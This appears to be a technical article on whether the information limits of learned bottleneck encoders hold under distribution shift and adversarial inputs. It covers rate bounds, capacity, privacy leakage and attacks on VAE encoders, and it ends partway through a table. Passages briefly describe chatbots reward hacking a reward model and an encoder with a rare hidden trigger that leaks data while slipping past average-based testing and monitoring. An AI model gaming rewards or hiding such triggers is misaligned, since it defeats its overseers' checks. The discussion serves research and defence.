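# Do the information limits of learned bottlenecks hold under distribution shift and adversarial inputs?

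## What does a learned bottleneck limit?

A learned bottleneck is a part of a machine-learning system that is trained to pass on a compressed version of its input, with a penalty during training on how much information gets through. Its encoder compresses an input x, such as an image or a sentence, into a representation z, usually a short list of numbers, and every later component works from z alone. Most bottleneck encoders deliberately add random noise, so the same x can produce a different z on different runs. The distribution of z for a given x is written p(z|x).

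Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) named and formalized the idea in *The information bottleneck method*. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave but keeps all the words, so a system that only needs the words can discard nearly everything else. Researchers have since used bottlenecks for more than compression, such as keeping private data from anyone who reads the representation. For those uses, it matters a great deal that the penalty limits only the mean number of bits per input over the training inputs.

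### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

A hypothetical door camera has an encoder that turns each frame into one of four symbols: empty, resident, courier or stranger. It encodes 97% of frames in the training footage as "empty" and 1% as each of the other symbols.

Entropy measures how uncertain such a symbol is before anyone reads it. It is the average of log2(1/probability), in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely symbols has 2. The camera's symbol has only 0.24 bits, because a guess of "empty" is nearly always right.

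The KL divergence between two distributions, KL(p || r), is the average of log2(p/r) over samples from p. This is the average number of extra bits needed to describe a sample from p with a code designed for r rather than p. It is zero when p and r are the same and positive otherwise.

Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the average number of bits that the representation carries about the input. It equals the entropy of z minus the uncertainty about z that remains once x is known, which comes from the encoder's own noise. The camera encoder has no noise, so its mutual information equals the entropy of z, 0.24 bits. With the same weights, the camera's mutual information would be 2 bits in a busy lobby where the four symbols turn up equally often, and 0 in a corridor that nobody uses.

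So "this encoder passes 0.24 bits" is an unfinished sentence. Mutual information belongs to a pair, an encoder together with a distribution of inputs, and the number means nothing until someone names the distribution. Two distributions matter here. P is the training distribution, over which training averaged the penalty. Q is the deployment distribution, the inputs that the system meets in use. (The largest value that any input distribution can produce is the encoder's capacity, 2 bits for the camera, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) equates with worst-case leakage.)

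### The objective and its bound

The information bottleneck objective of Tishby and colleagues balances two mutual informations. Let Y be whatever the system needs to predict. In the form that machine-learning papers now use, one looks for the encoder that maximises

```
I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)
```

where β ≥ 0 sets how heavily each bit about the input counts against the encoder. The 1999 paper takes the distribution of X as fixed from the start. That is a natural assumption in a theory of compression, and all the later trouble over changed inputs comes from it.

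For a neural network I(X;Z) is hard to compute, because it requires the overall distribution of z, mixed over every possible input. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got round this with a stand-in, a reference distribution r(z), which many papers call the prior or the variational marginal. Their method, VIB for short, minimises

```
average over training examples of  [ −log q(y|z) + β R(x) ]
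where  R(x) = KL( p(z|x) || r(z) )
```

The first term is the prediction loss, where q(y|z) is a second network, the decoder, that predicts the label from the representation. R(x) is the rate of the input x. Usually the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate of z, and r(z) is a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in each coordinate. Each coordinate then adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats to the rate (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A coordinate with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 adds about 9 bits, while one with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds none because its distribution matches r(z).

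The rate is useful because its average bounds the mutual information from above. Write E_P for an average over P, and p_P(z) for the mixture of representations that inputs from P produce. Splitting the logarithm gives

```
E_P[R(x)] = E_P[ KL( p(z|x) || p_P(z) ) ] + KL( p_P(z) || r(z) )
          = I_P(X;Z) + KL( p_P(z) || r(z) )  ≥  I_P(X;Z)
```

The last divergence is the slack in the bound, and it is zero when r(z) equals the true mixture. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) interprets the average rate as the average number of bits needed to encode a representation with a code built for r(z).

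P appears twice in this derivation, in the average on the left and inside the mixture p_P(z), and in practice P means the N examples in the training set. The same two lines hold with Q in place of P, so the inequality still holds on new inputs, but the average rate on its left-hand side may not stay small. Suppose the camera's reference distribution matches its training footage, so that an "empty" frame has a rate of 0.04 bits and any other frame 6.6. The average rate is then 0.24 bits on the training footage and about 5 bits in the busy lobby. The lobby rate is still a valid bound on the mutual information there, which is 2 bits, but training did not reduce either the lobby rate or the lobby mutual information.

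Even on P, β does not set a ceiling in bits. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that when each input has exactly one correct label, as in most classification datasets, a representation that copies only the label is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. Raising β therefore does not move the encoder through successive levels of compression. Alemi and colleagues found something similar with a small generative model, on data whose true hidden variable carried 0.5 nats. Training with the standard objective, which amounts to β = 1, gave a rate of 0.0002 nats, while training the same model towards an explicit target rate gave 0.4999. Both versions reproduced the data. Quoting a limit therefore requires measuring the average rate after training. The encoder also needs noise, or outputs rounded to finite precision, because a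 noiseless map between continuous quantities can have infinite mutual information.

Measured limits can be loose. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, identifying the digit takes log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. The best VIB classifiers in the 2016 paper had average rates on the order of 10 to 100 bits. The rate is only an upper bound on the information the encoder passes on, so the true amount may be lower, but a rate that high leaves room for a good deal besides the digit.

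An average can also mislead when Q equals P. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) repeats an example due to Smith, described here with a random 128-bit key. Channel A outputs the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. Channel B always outputs the first 17 bits. Channel A has the lower mutual information, 16.17 bits against 17, yet someone who reads it gets the entire key one time in eight, while someone who reads channel B guesses the key with probability 2^−111. With a matched reference distribution, the rate for channel A is 128 bits for one key in eight and 0.19 bits for the rest. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) traces the problem to the measure's origin in Shannon's theory, which concerns many uses of a channel, whereas an attacker may need only one output.

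### Reasons for wanting a limit

How much this matters depends on the bottleneck's purpose. If the purpose is efficiency, it makes sense to limit the average number of bits, because the bandwidth bill depends on average use. An unusual input that takes more bits adds only a little to the bill.

Generalisation, meaning good performance on new examples, is the motive closest to VIB's origins. In the MNIST test, the VIB network had an error of 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same network without regularisation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, later proved a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss for an encoder fixed in advance. The bound scales roughly as the square root of (I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n, where n is the number of training examples and I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z carries about the input beyond what the label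 already gives. If the same examples also train the encoder, the bound needs another term for how much the encoder has absorbed from the training set. A counterexample shows that the bound fails without this term, because an encoder can compress heavily and still overfit. The paper describes controlling the bottleneck as one way to control generalisation error, but not a necessary one. Its theorems also assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so they don't cover a Q that differs from P.

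Privacy requires more than a limit on the number of bits. When a phone and a server share the work of running a language model, the phone sends intermediate activations, and an eavesdropper can try to reconstruct the prompt from them. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes passing those activations through a narrow adapter. Its bound comes from counting the values that r bounded numbers of finite precision can take, so it is a hard cap, a limit that follows from the construction and needs no average over P. But even one bit can reveal something sensitive, such as a medical diagnosis. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) notes that when the data correlate with a sensitive attribute, the bottleneck objective's control of rate and task relevance does not prevent disclosure. The strictest remedy it considers is to require a representation statistically independent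 of the sensitive variable.

Finally, a designer may want to keep a component from learning something. Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Reward models learn to favor accidental cues, such as length, and the chatbot learns to exploit this, which researchers call reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts a variational bottleneck inside the reward model to block cues unrelated to preference. This use depends heavily on the limit holding, because the chatbot's training keeps producing answers that the reward model was not trained on.

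### Three kinds of failure

A bottleneck that worked in training can fail in three ways during deployment, and evidence about one often reveals little about the others.

**Excess information** means that more bits get through than in training, as with the camera in the lobby. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a VIB classifier on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and tested how well the rate R(x) alone could tell ordinary test pictures from foreign ones. Given one of each, the foreign picture had the higher rate about 98% of the time when it was random noise and 93% when it was a handwritten digit, where guessing would score 50%. So the encoder tends to produce higher rates on inputs unlike its training data. This is a small case study on one dataset, and the rate is only an upper bound on the mutual information,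 so a higher rate doesn't show that the mutual information rose. A high rate also doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since one handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate and a confident, correct label.

With **changed content**, about the same number of bits get through, but they are about something else. Suppose the camera learned "courier" from brown uniforms, and at a new address the residents like brown coats. "Courier" now reveals what a resident is wearing, but counting bits cannot detect this because the symbols keep their old frequencies and the mutual information stays at 0.24 bits. The 2018 experiment includes a mild case. When the clothing pictures were mirrored left to right, ranking by rate put only 69% of pairs in the correct order, and most classes apart from footwear showed little change.

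Unwanted content can also be present from the beginning. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examined the final scores that a model assigns to its possible next words, which are about as narrow an output as such a model has. It found that attributes of the input that nobody had asked about could still be recovered from those scores. The scores did not come from a bottleneck with an information penalty, so the result is an analogy here, but it suggests that narrowness alone may not select the right content.

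**Attacker control** means that the bottleneck sends the usual number and kind of bits, but someone else sets their values. For example, a burglar who puts on a brown uniform makes the camera send "courier", a symbol it sends every day. Mutual information is nearly useless for describing this. If the burglar turns up in the same uniform every time, the distribution of those inputs has a single point, so its entropy and I(X;Z) are both zero bits, even though the burglar has decided exactly what the later components receive. The 2016 paper reported that VIB classifiers resist adversarial inputs better than ordinary networks do, which is a claim about this kind of failure, but the information bound does not imply it.

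The cause of a change in the inputs matters, as does the kind of failure that follows. Under natural shift, such as a new building or season, inputs with extreme rates may stay rare, in which case the average rate moves only a little. An attacker who can query the encoder, or who has a copy of it, can search for those inputs and send only those. In Smith's example, the damaging keys make up one eighth of P, but an attacker who influences the choice of key can make Q consist entirely of them.

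Reward models face a case between distribution shift and adversarial attack. Nobody attacks the reward model, but the chatbot is trained to raise its score, and this leads away from ordinary answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked answers were outliers in the bottleneck's representation, far from the answers the chatbot gave before this training. They used that distance to build a detector and a second penalty that discourages the chatbot from moving so far. The bottleneck alone improved on an ordinary reward model, and the second penalty improved the results further, so filtering the cues on the training distribution was not enough once an optimiser was choosing the inputs.

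## How much more information can get through when the inputs change?

When the hypothetical door camera moved from its quiet doorway to a busy lobby, its average rate rose from 0.24 bits to about 5. How much a rate can rise depends on how much the deployment distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. Two standard methods use that difference to put an upper bound on the rate. One compares the densities of P and Q input by input, and the other uses the KL divergence between them. Both work reasonably well for mild natural shift but poorly against someone who picks the inputs.

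### A ceiling from the density ratio

Suppose that no input is more than M times as common in deployment as in training, so that Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every x. Rates are never negative, so

```
E_Q[R(x)] = Σ Q(x) R(x)  ≤  Σ M P(x) R(x) = M · E_P[R(x)]
```

with integrals in place of sums for continuous inputs. The average rate bounds the mutual information under any distribution, so I_Q(X;Z) is at most M·E_P[R(x)] as well. In the lobby, the symbols for residents, couriers and strangers each go from 1% of frames to 25%. If each kind of frame still looks as it did in training, M is 25 and the ceiling is about 6 bits, not far above the true average rate of 5.

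If the number of visitors doubles, M is 2 and the average rate can at most double. An attacker can raise M much further by restricting the inputs to a set that makes up a share p of P, keeping their relative proportions, which gives M = 1/p. If p is one in a million, the average rate can be up to a million times the training average, and it is easy to write down an encoder that comes close to this limit.

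### An encoder with a rare trigger

Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 independent random bits. The encoder outputs one fixed symbol unless the first 20 bits are all ones. Then it outputs the other 80 bits unchanged. This encoder adapts channel A, the key-leaking channel from the previous section. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* uses a trigger of only three bits for that channel. A longer trigger makes the leak harder to detect from an average.

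A random string sets off the trigger once in 2^20 times, or about once in a million. The encoder has no noise, so its mutual information equals the entropy of its output. Whether the trigger occurred contributes about 0.00002 bits, and the 80 bits sent when it occurs contribute about 0.00008, for a total of about 0.0001 bits. If Q always sets the first 20 bits to one and leaves the rest random, each output is 80 random bits and the mutual information is 80 bits, more than 800,000 times its value under P.

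The density ratio M is 2^20 here, which gives a ceiling of 101.4 bits. If the reference distribution matches the training outputs, the average rate under Q is 100 bits, so the ceiling is nearly exact. However, it doesn't protect the secret, which has only 100 bits.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 91% chance of missing the trigger, and a 95% chance of hitting it takes around 3.1 million inputs. Even if the smaller test hit the trigger once, the average rate would be 0.001 bits, which hardly looks alarming. The highest rate would reveal the problem, because the trigger's rate is 100 bits and every other input's is roughly a millionth of a bit. So it makes sense for evaluations to report the highest rate as well as the mean, although that maximum covers only the inputs tested.

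Monitoring the average rate in deployment has a similar weakness. One extra triggered input among a million adds only 0.0001 bits to the average but reveals 80 bits to anyone who reads the representation. More frequent triggers should be detectable, since the average rises to about 1 bit, ten thousand times its training value, if 1% of inputs carry the trigger.

This encoder shows what a limit on the average permits, though nobody would deliberately build it for a camera or a chatbot. The next section covers whether training could produce anything like it.

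### A ceiling from the KL divergence

The density ratio depends on the single input whose frequency grows most. A different inequality, due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, replaces it with the KL divergence from P to Q, an average over all inputs. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) gives it in a form that applies to any function of the input. With the rate as that function, and everything in nats,

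```
E_Q[R(x)]  ≤  KL(Q || P) + ln E_P[ e^R(x) ]
```

The first term on the right measures how far the input distribution has shifted. The second depends only on the encoder, the reference distribution and P, and it gives exponentially more weight to inputs with high rates. The inequality also holds in bits, with 2 in place of e and a base-2 logarithm.

The proof takes one line. Let Q* be the distribution whose density is proportional to P(x)·e^R(x), which is P tilted towards high-rate inputs. Writing out the definition of KL(Q || Q*) and rearranging gives

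```
E_Q[R(x)] = KL(Q || P) + ln E_P[ e^R(x) ] − KL(Q || Q*)
```

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the subtracted last term cannot lower the right-hand side, which gives the inequality. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states this identity in a more general form and gives the condition for the bound to be exact, which is Q = Q*.

For the camera, 2^R(x) is one divided by the training share of the frame's symbol. Its average over P is therefore 4, the number of symbols, and the logarithm of that average is 2 bits. The divergence from the training footage to the lobby is 2.99 bits, so the ceiling is 4.99 bits. This equals the average rate in the lobby because all four symbols are equally common there, which makes the lobby Q* for this encoder. For the triggered encoder, fixing 20 random bits adds 20 bits of divergence, and the logarithm term is 80 bits. The ceiling is therefore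 100 bits, which again equals the true average rate.

The inequality is weaker for small shifts. Suppose visits to the doorway double, so that the three rare symbols each make up 2% of frames. The average rate rises from 0.24 to 0.44 bits, but the ceiling is 2.02, because the exponential term is 2 bits even when Q equals P. One can repair this by applying the inequality to a multiple of the rate. *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms* (2022) states it for an arbitrary function, so it holds for λR(x) with any λ > 0, and dividing by λ gives

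```
E_Q[R(x)]  ≤  ( KL(Q || P) + ln E_P[ e^(λR(x)) ] ) / λ
```

With λ near 0.16, the upper bound for the busier doorway falls to 0.44 bits, which is the exact value. Small shifts generally need a small λ.

The exponential average also has to be finite, a condition that *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) includes in its statement of the result. Ordinary bottleneck encoders can violate it. With the usual bell-curve reference distribution, a coordinate with mean μ adds μ²/2 nats to the rate. If μ follows a bell curve with variance 1 or more across the training inputs, the average of e^(μ²/2) is infinite and there is no ceiling, though a smaller λ can restore it.

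That average is hard to estimate from data because rare inputs with enormous rates can dominate it. A sample of 100,000 strings has a 91% chance of containing no trigger. Every rate in such a sample is almost zero, so the estimated exponential term is almost zero too. The estimated ceiling under the triggered Q is then 20 bits, although the actual mutual information is 80 bits. The theorem is sound, but a ceiling estimated from a sample is guaranteed only if something else limits the rates that the sample missed.

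### Inputs that the training distribution does not cover

Neither ceiling exists when Q gives positive probability to inputs that have zero probability under P. The density ratio is infinite on those inputs, so the KL divergence is infinite too. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) makes this explicit in the definition it uses for this family of divergences. Suppose someone removes every string that begins with 20 ones from the training distribution but leaves the encoder unchanged. The mutual information is then exactly zero under P, as is the average rate, but it is still 80 bits under the triggered Q.

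Strictly speaking, every new photograph is in this situation, because it is not among the N training examples. To say anything about new photographs, we have to treat the examples as a sample from a wider distribution and argue that the average rate is low there too. That argument is reasonable for tomorrow's frames from the same camera, but much weaker for an image that an optimiser has adjusted into a pattern no camera would record, because the wider distribution may not include such an image in any sense.

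An attacker may also send one particular input repeatedly. If P is a smooth distribution over continuous inputs, any single point has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite even when the point looks ordinary. These inequalities describe populations of inputs and are poorly suited to judging individual chosen ones.

### The worst case over all input distributions

If Q is unknown, a designer can fall back on the encoder's capacity, which covers every Q:

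```
C = max over Q of  I_Q(X;Z)
```

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes capacity as a thought experiment in which one may change the input distribution. Once an encoder is deployed, an attacker can actually change that distribution.

Capacity has a useful second form, known as the redundancy-capacity theorem, which connects it to the rates of individual inputs. In the notation used here, the formula in *Double Descent Risk and Volume Saturation Effects* (2020) becomes

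```
C = min over r of  max over x of  KL( p(z|x) || r(z) )
```

So the capacity equals the smallest maximum rate that can be achieved by choosing the reference distribution r(z). *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits this result to Robert Gallager, who proved it for data compression. He studied how to design one code for a source whose statistics are unknown, where the redundancy is the number of extra bits needed because they are unknown. Here each input x corresponds to a possible source, and r(z) to the code.

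For the first half of the theorem, C is at most the maximum rate for any r, because the mutual information under any Q is at most the average rate, which is at most the maximum. For the other half, the r that gives the lowest average rate for a fixed Q is the true mixture p_Q(z). This follows from the decomposition of the average rate into mutual information plus slack, and the lowest average rate is exactly I_Q(X;Z). Capacity is therefore the maximum over Q of the minimum over r of the average rate. A minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped under suitable conditions (the 2024 paper assumes a compact and convex family of distributions). After the swap, the worst Q for each r puts all its weight on the inputs with the highest rate, so the average equals the maximum rate.

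A designer would use the easy half. If R(x) ≤ c for every possible x, then at most c bits get through on average, whatever Q is. The hard half guarantees that the best choice of r makes this bound equal to the capacity. For the camera, the reference distribution fitted to the training footage gives a maximum rate of 6.6 bits, while a uniform one gives every frame a rate of 2 bits, which equals the capacity.

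The camera's average rate on its own training footage is 2 bits with the uniform reference distribution, compared with 0.24 bits with the fitted one. Training that minimises the average rate will therefore settle on the fitted distribution, even though the uniform one is better for proving a limit that covers every input.

If an encoder has a large capacity, no choice of r can keep the rate low for most of its outputs. For one of the triggered encoder's outputs to have a rate of 70 bits or less, r must assign it a probability of at least 2^−70. At most 2^70 outputs can have that much probability, which is about one in a thousand of the 2^80 strings the encoder can send. Neri Merhav and Meir Feder proved a general version of this result, which the 2013 paper also reports. They showed that the code with the best worst-case performance is close to the best possible for most sources.

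In practice, the maximum is hard to find because it covers every possible input, and an image encoder has far too many to try. Searching for the largest rate gives only a lower limit on the maximum, since a better search might find a higher rate. To get a valid upper limit, one has to build it into the encoder or prove it by analysis, and a later section explains how.

### A high rate without much information

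The rate can also greatly overstate what gets through. For example, an encoder might add noise to a single number X, so that Z = X + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If X also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance S, the mutual information is ½·log2(1 + S) bits. This is 1 bit at a training variance of 3 and 5 bits at a deployment variance of 1023.

The density ratio is unbounded in this case, even though P covers every number, because the tails of the wider bell curve fall off more slowly. The capacity is also infinite, so adding noise alone doesn't set a limit that holds for all inputs. Spreading the inputs further apart always makes them easier to distinguish through noise of fixed size.

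Suppose the reference distribution stays as training left it, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4, which matches Z exactly on P. The rate of an input is then

```
R(x) = ln 2 + (1 + x²)/8 − ½   nats
```

On P the average rate is 1 bit, equal to the mutual information. On Q it is about 185 bits, of which 5 are mutual information. The other 180 are slack, the divergence between the representations that Q produces and those that r(z) was fitted to. The average rate is still a valid upper bound on the mutual information, but it is 37 times as large.

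The difference between rate and mutual information is even clearer with a single input. The rate of x = 32 is about 185 bits. If Q always gives x = 32, the mutual information is zero because the input never varies. If Q gives 32 or −32 with equal probability, the rate is still about 185 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit.

A high R(x) means that the representation is unusual compared with the reference distribution, but it doesn't prove that information got through. The clothing classifier's higher rates on foreign pictures therefore support using the rate as an alarm, but not as a count of the bits that got through. However, a low average rate on Q does prove that the mutual information on Q is low.

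When samples from Q are available, a simple remedy is to fit a new reference distribution to the representations seen in deployment and recompute the average rate on fresh samples. In this example, a bell curve with variance 1024 lowers the rate from 185 bits to 5. The new rate applies only to that Q, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes methods.

The table compares the three examples, in bits. "Divergence ceiling" means the Donsker–Varadhan bound with λ = 1. For the noisy number, setting λ near 1.33 would lower this ceiling from 243 to the exact value, 185.

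| | Camera in the lobby | Triggered encoder | Noisy number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information under P | 0.24 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Mutual information under Q | 2 | 80 | 5 |
| Average rate under Q | 5.0 | 100 | 185 |
| Density-ratio ceiling | 6.0 | 101.4 | none |
| Divergence ceiling | 5.0 | 100 | 243 |
| Capacity | 2 | 80 | infinite |

### Rare disclosure in privacy research

Privacy researchers have found the same weakness when asking how much a released output reveals about the person behind it. Zhang and Vorobeychik discuss it in their work on Residual-PAC Privacy, a framework that measures how much privacy remains after a release. Seeing the output z raises the log-probability of the true input x by log(P(x|z)/P(x)), and mutual information is the average of this quantity. Zhang and Vorobeychik point out that a limit on the average need not limit the largest value, so arbitrarily large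 disclosures can occur as long as they are rare.

Their argument is short. If a disclosure of at least L bits happens with probability p, the mutual information should be at least about p·L. A budget of β bits therefore excludes the disclosure only when p·L is greater than β. With a budget of 0.1 bits, a complete disclosure of a 100-bit secret can happen once in a thousand releases. The step to p·L isn't exact, because the log-ratio can be negative elsewhere and pull the average down, but this can lower the total by at most 1.44p bits, so the conclusion survives. For the rate R(x), which is never negative, no correction is needed. (A secret that takes continuous values is an exception of sorts, since revealing it perfectly with any positive probability would make the mutual information infinite.)

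The paper's example is a mechanism called name-and-shame, which publishes its whole input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. For a secret X with entropy H(X), the mutual information between X and the output is p·H(X), so a small enough p satisfies any budget above zero.

Name-and-shame discloses secrets at random, and no choice of input makes disclosure more likely. With a 100-bit secret and a disclosure probability p of one in a thousand, its capacity is 0.1 bits, the same as its mutual information on random secrets. The triggered encoder's disclosures instead depend on the input, so an attacker can cause them at will. Limiting the capacity would rule out the triggered encoder, but it would still allow name-and-shame to expose one person in a thousand completely.

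Issa and colleagues similarly show that capacity underestimates leakage because it counts only what a reader can reconstruct reliably. Their alternative, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can improve someone's chance of guessing any function of the input. Name-and-shame raises the chance of guessing the 100-bit secret from 2^−100 to about one in a thousand, a factor of roughly 2^90, so its maximal leakage is about 90 bits. The triggered encoder's maximal leakage is 80 bits, even on the original random strings, because the measure depends on which inputs are possible and not on how common they are. Two measures of the same encoder on the same distribution can therefore differ by a factor of 800,000. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) reports that maximal leakage is always at least as large as mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple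 of it.

The testing problem remains even with a stricter measure. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage from data grows without limit as the probability of the rarest possible input goes to zero. They suggest designing mechanisms that people can analyse directly.

When the inputs come from P, an inequality that Zhang and Vorobeychik use shows that a small mutual information limits how much the output can improve an adversary's success rate. If the adversary starts with a 50% chance of guessing some yes-or-no fact about the input, an output carrying 0.0001 bits can raise it to at most 50.6%. This holds for the triggered encoder on random strings, however the adversary uses the output. Under the triggered Q, the mutual information is 80 bits and the inequality no longer limits the adversary. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) gives two objections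 to mutual information as a privacy measure, that it depends on P and that it does not measure the probability of a correct guess.

*Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) keeps mutual information as the measure but drops the fixed distribution. It calls a channel private only if I(X;Z) is small for all possible distributions of X, possibly subject to some constraints. This limits the channel's capacity or, when there are constraints, its capacity over the permitted distributions. The limit also slows learning. In a d-dimensional problem with a limit of I* on each observation, n private observations are about as useful as n·I*/d ordinary ones.

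## Why does training leave the encoder free on inputs it has not seen?

Ordinary training has no reason to create the triggered encoder of the previous section. But if no training example sets off the trigger, nothing in the loss would remove it either. To see why, suppose an input x occurs s(x) times among the N training examples. With repeated inputs grouped together, the VIB loss is

```
(1/N) · Σ s(x) · [ prediction loss on x + β R(x) ]
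```

where the sum runs over every possible input. An input that never occurs has s(x) = 0, so its bracket adds nothing to the loss, however large it is. Extra bits raise the loss on a training image, but on any other image they are free.

If the encoder were a lookup table with a separate row for each input, training would leave the row for an unseen input at its starting values. A single appearance of that input would give its row the same optimum as a thousand appearances, provided the decoder and the reference distribution were held fixed, because the count multiplies both terms in the bracket. But that appearance would correct only that input's row, and 2^80 different strings set off the trigger.

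### A table with empty rows

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, built and trained such a table. Their model is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a bottleneck whose decoder rebuilds the input instead of predicting a label. Its standard loss is the reconstruction error plus the rate, and the β-VAE variant multiplies the rate by a chosen β.

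In this small version, inputs and representations are both numbered points. Row i of the encoder table gives the probability of each representation j for input i. These probabilities form a single hump, and training can adjust its centre and width separately for each row. The decoder is a similar table, with one hump for each j. This design represents a network with enough capacity to learn any relationship between inputs and representations.

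The researchers drew a random sample from a known distribution and counted how often each input i came up, which gives s_i. Write p(j|i) for the encoder, q(i|j) for the decoder and r(j) for the reference distribution. Up to constants, training then minimises

```
Σ_i Σ_j  s_i p(j|i) · log( s_i p(j|i) / ( q(i|j) r(j) ) )
```

The count s_i multiplies everything in row i, so rows with a zero count drop out of the sum. After training, those rows depended entirely on their initial values.

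The decoder came out smooth, with neighbouring representations producing similar outputs. This is a little surprising, because shuffling the representations would not change the distribution of generated outputs. Cemgil and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the encoder's noise, which maps each input to many nearby values of z during training, so the decoder has to rebuild the input from all of them. The encoder's inputs are not spread out in this way, and its table was erratic, with neighbouring inputs sent to distant representations, even though the model as a whole fitted the data fairly well. Judging this model by its generated outputs would therefore reveal very little about the encoder.

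### Networks share their weights

The training loss gives zero weight to inputs the encoder has not seen, so it does not directly constrain their representations. If the encoder were a lookup table, training would leave those representations entirely free. In a neural network, every input passes through the same weights, so training on one image also changes the representations of others. How the encoder represents unseen inputs therefore depends on how the network generalises.

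Real encoders represent test images much better than the table, which, taken literally, would give each one an arbitrary representation. Cemgil and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an ordinary VAE's representations of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it predicted whether a person wore eyeglasses with 95.6% accuracy. So the objection is reasonable for ordinary new inputs.

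Generalisation gives much less protection against an attacker, who can look for inputs where it fails. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (Khan and Storkey, 2022) describes how to search for small changes that exploit this. Adding a small change η to an image moves its representation by a squared distance of roughly ηᵀGη, where G is a matrix built from the encoder's derivatives at that image. The most damaging direction is the top eigenvector of G, along which the encoder stretches its input the most. Moving MNIST and FashionMNIST images in this direction barely changed how they looked but greatly changed their reconstructions.

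Random noise is a poor substitute for this search because an encoder can pass a test with it and still fail badly in some direction. If an encoder maps a 784-pixel image to 64 numbers and we consider only its mean, at most 64 independent directions in the image have any effect on z. The worst direction therefore moves z at least 784/64, or about 12, times as far in squared distance as a random direction does on average. If only one direction has any effect, the factor is 784.

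Cemgil and colleagues showed experimentally how badly an encoder can fail on inputs it has not seen. They trained the encoder and decoder without a classification task, froze the encoder, and then trained a linear classifier on its mean outputs. For each test image, they searched for a change of at most 0.1 per pixel that would flip the classifier's answer. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. They ran 100 steps from each of 10 starting points.

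The CelebA tests used 17 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the person has a moustache. Classifiers using the VAE's representation scored between 71.4% and 97.8% without an attack and 0.0% on all 17 tasks under attack. On MNIST and colour MNIST (digits in seven colours), accuracy also fell quickly as larger changes to the image were allowed. A convolutional network did somewhat better than a fully connected one but was still not robust. Weaker attacks typically left accuracy much higher, which is a reason to distrust robustness figures based on weak attacks.

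In one example, the attack on the baldness classifier moved the representation close to that of a clearly different person. This is attacker control as defined in the first section. The experiments did not measure the rate of the attacked images, so we can't tell from them whether more bits passed through the bottleneck.

### Giving the neighbours some weight

One response is to include some of the missing inputs in the loss. For each training image, the smooth encoder (SE) uses PGD to search for a nearby image whose representation differs as much as possible, then adds a loss term that penalises the difference. The decoder is not trained to reconstruct these images, so it still learns only from real data.

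On CelebA, with a radius of 0.1 in both training and the attack, the smooth encoder raised accuracy under attack from zero to 86.5% for baldness and 84.4% for moustaches. Accuracy under attack was 33.0% for eyeglasses, 1.1% for smiling and 0.6% for lipstick. Accuracy without an attack changed by at most 3 percentage points. Part of the difference between attributes may come from how common each one is. A classifier that nearly always answers "not bald" will be right about most faces and hard to flip, while smiling is closer to an even split. How common an attribute is can't be the whole explanation, because the attack flipped every correct answer about baldness with the ordinary VAE.

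Choosing the neighbours at random instead of with an adversarial attack gave only limited improvements on colour MNIST. This fits the dimension count above, because random neighbours seldom lie in the directions that matter.

The same group then found that an encoder may fail even on its own decoder's output. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020), they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, feeding each output back in. With an ordinary VAE, the picture drifted away from the original. Generated images are generally absent from the training set, so the training loss gives them zero weight too, and the paper argues that even a perfect minimum of the VAE loss would not prevent the drift.

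Their remedy, AVAE, encodes a training image, decodes the representation, encodes the result again, and penalises the distance between the two representations. It needs no attacks during training. A variant called AVAE-SS applies the same idea to a finished VAE, using images from its decoder instead of the original data. The table gives the percentage of colour MNIST digits that survived the attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

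| Encoder | No attack | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 | Training time relative to VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
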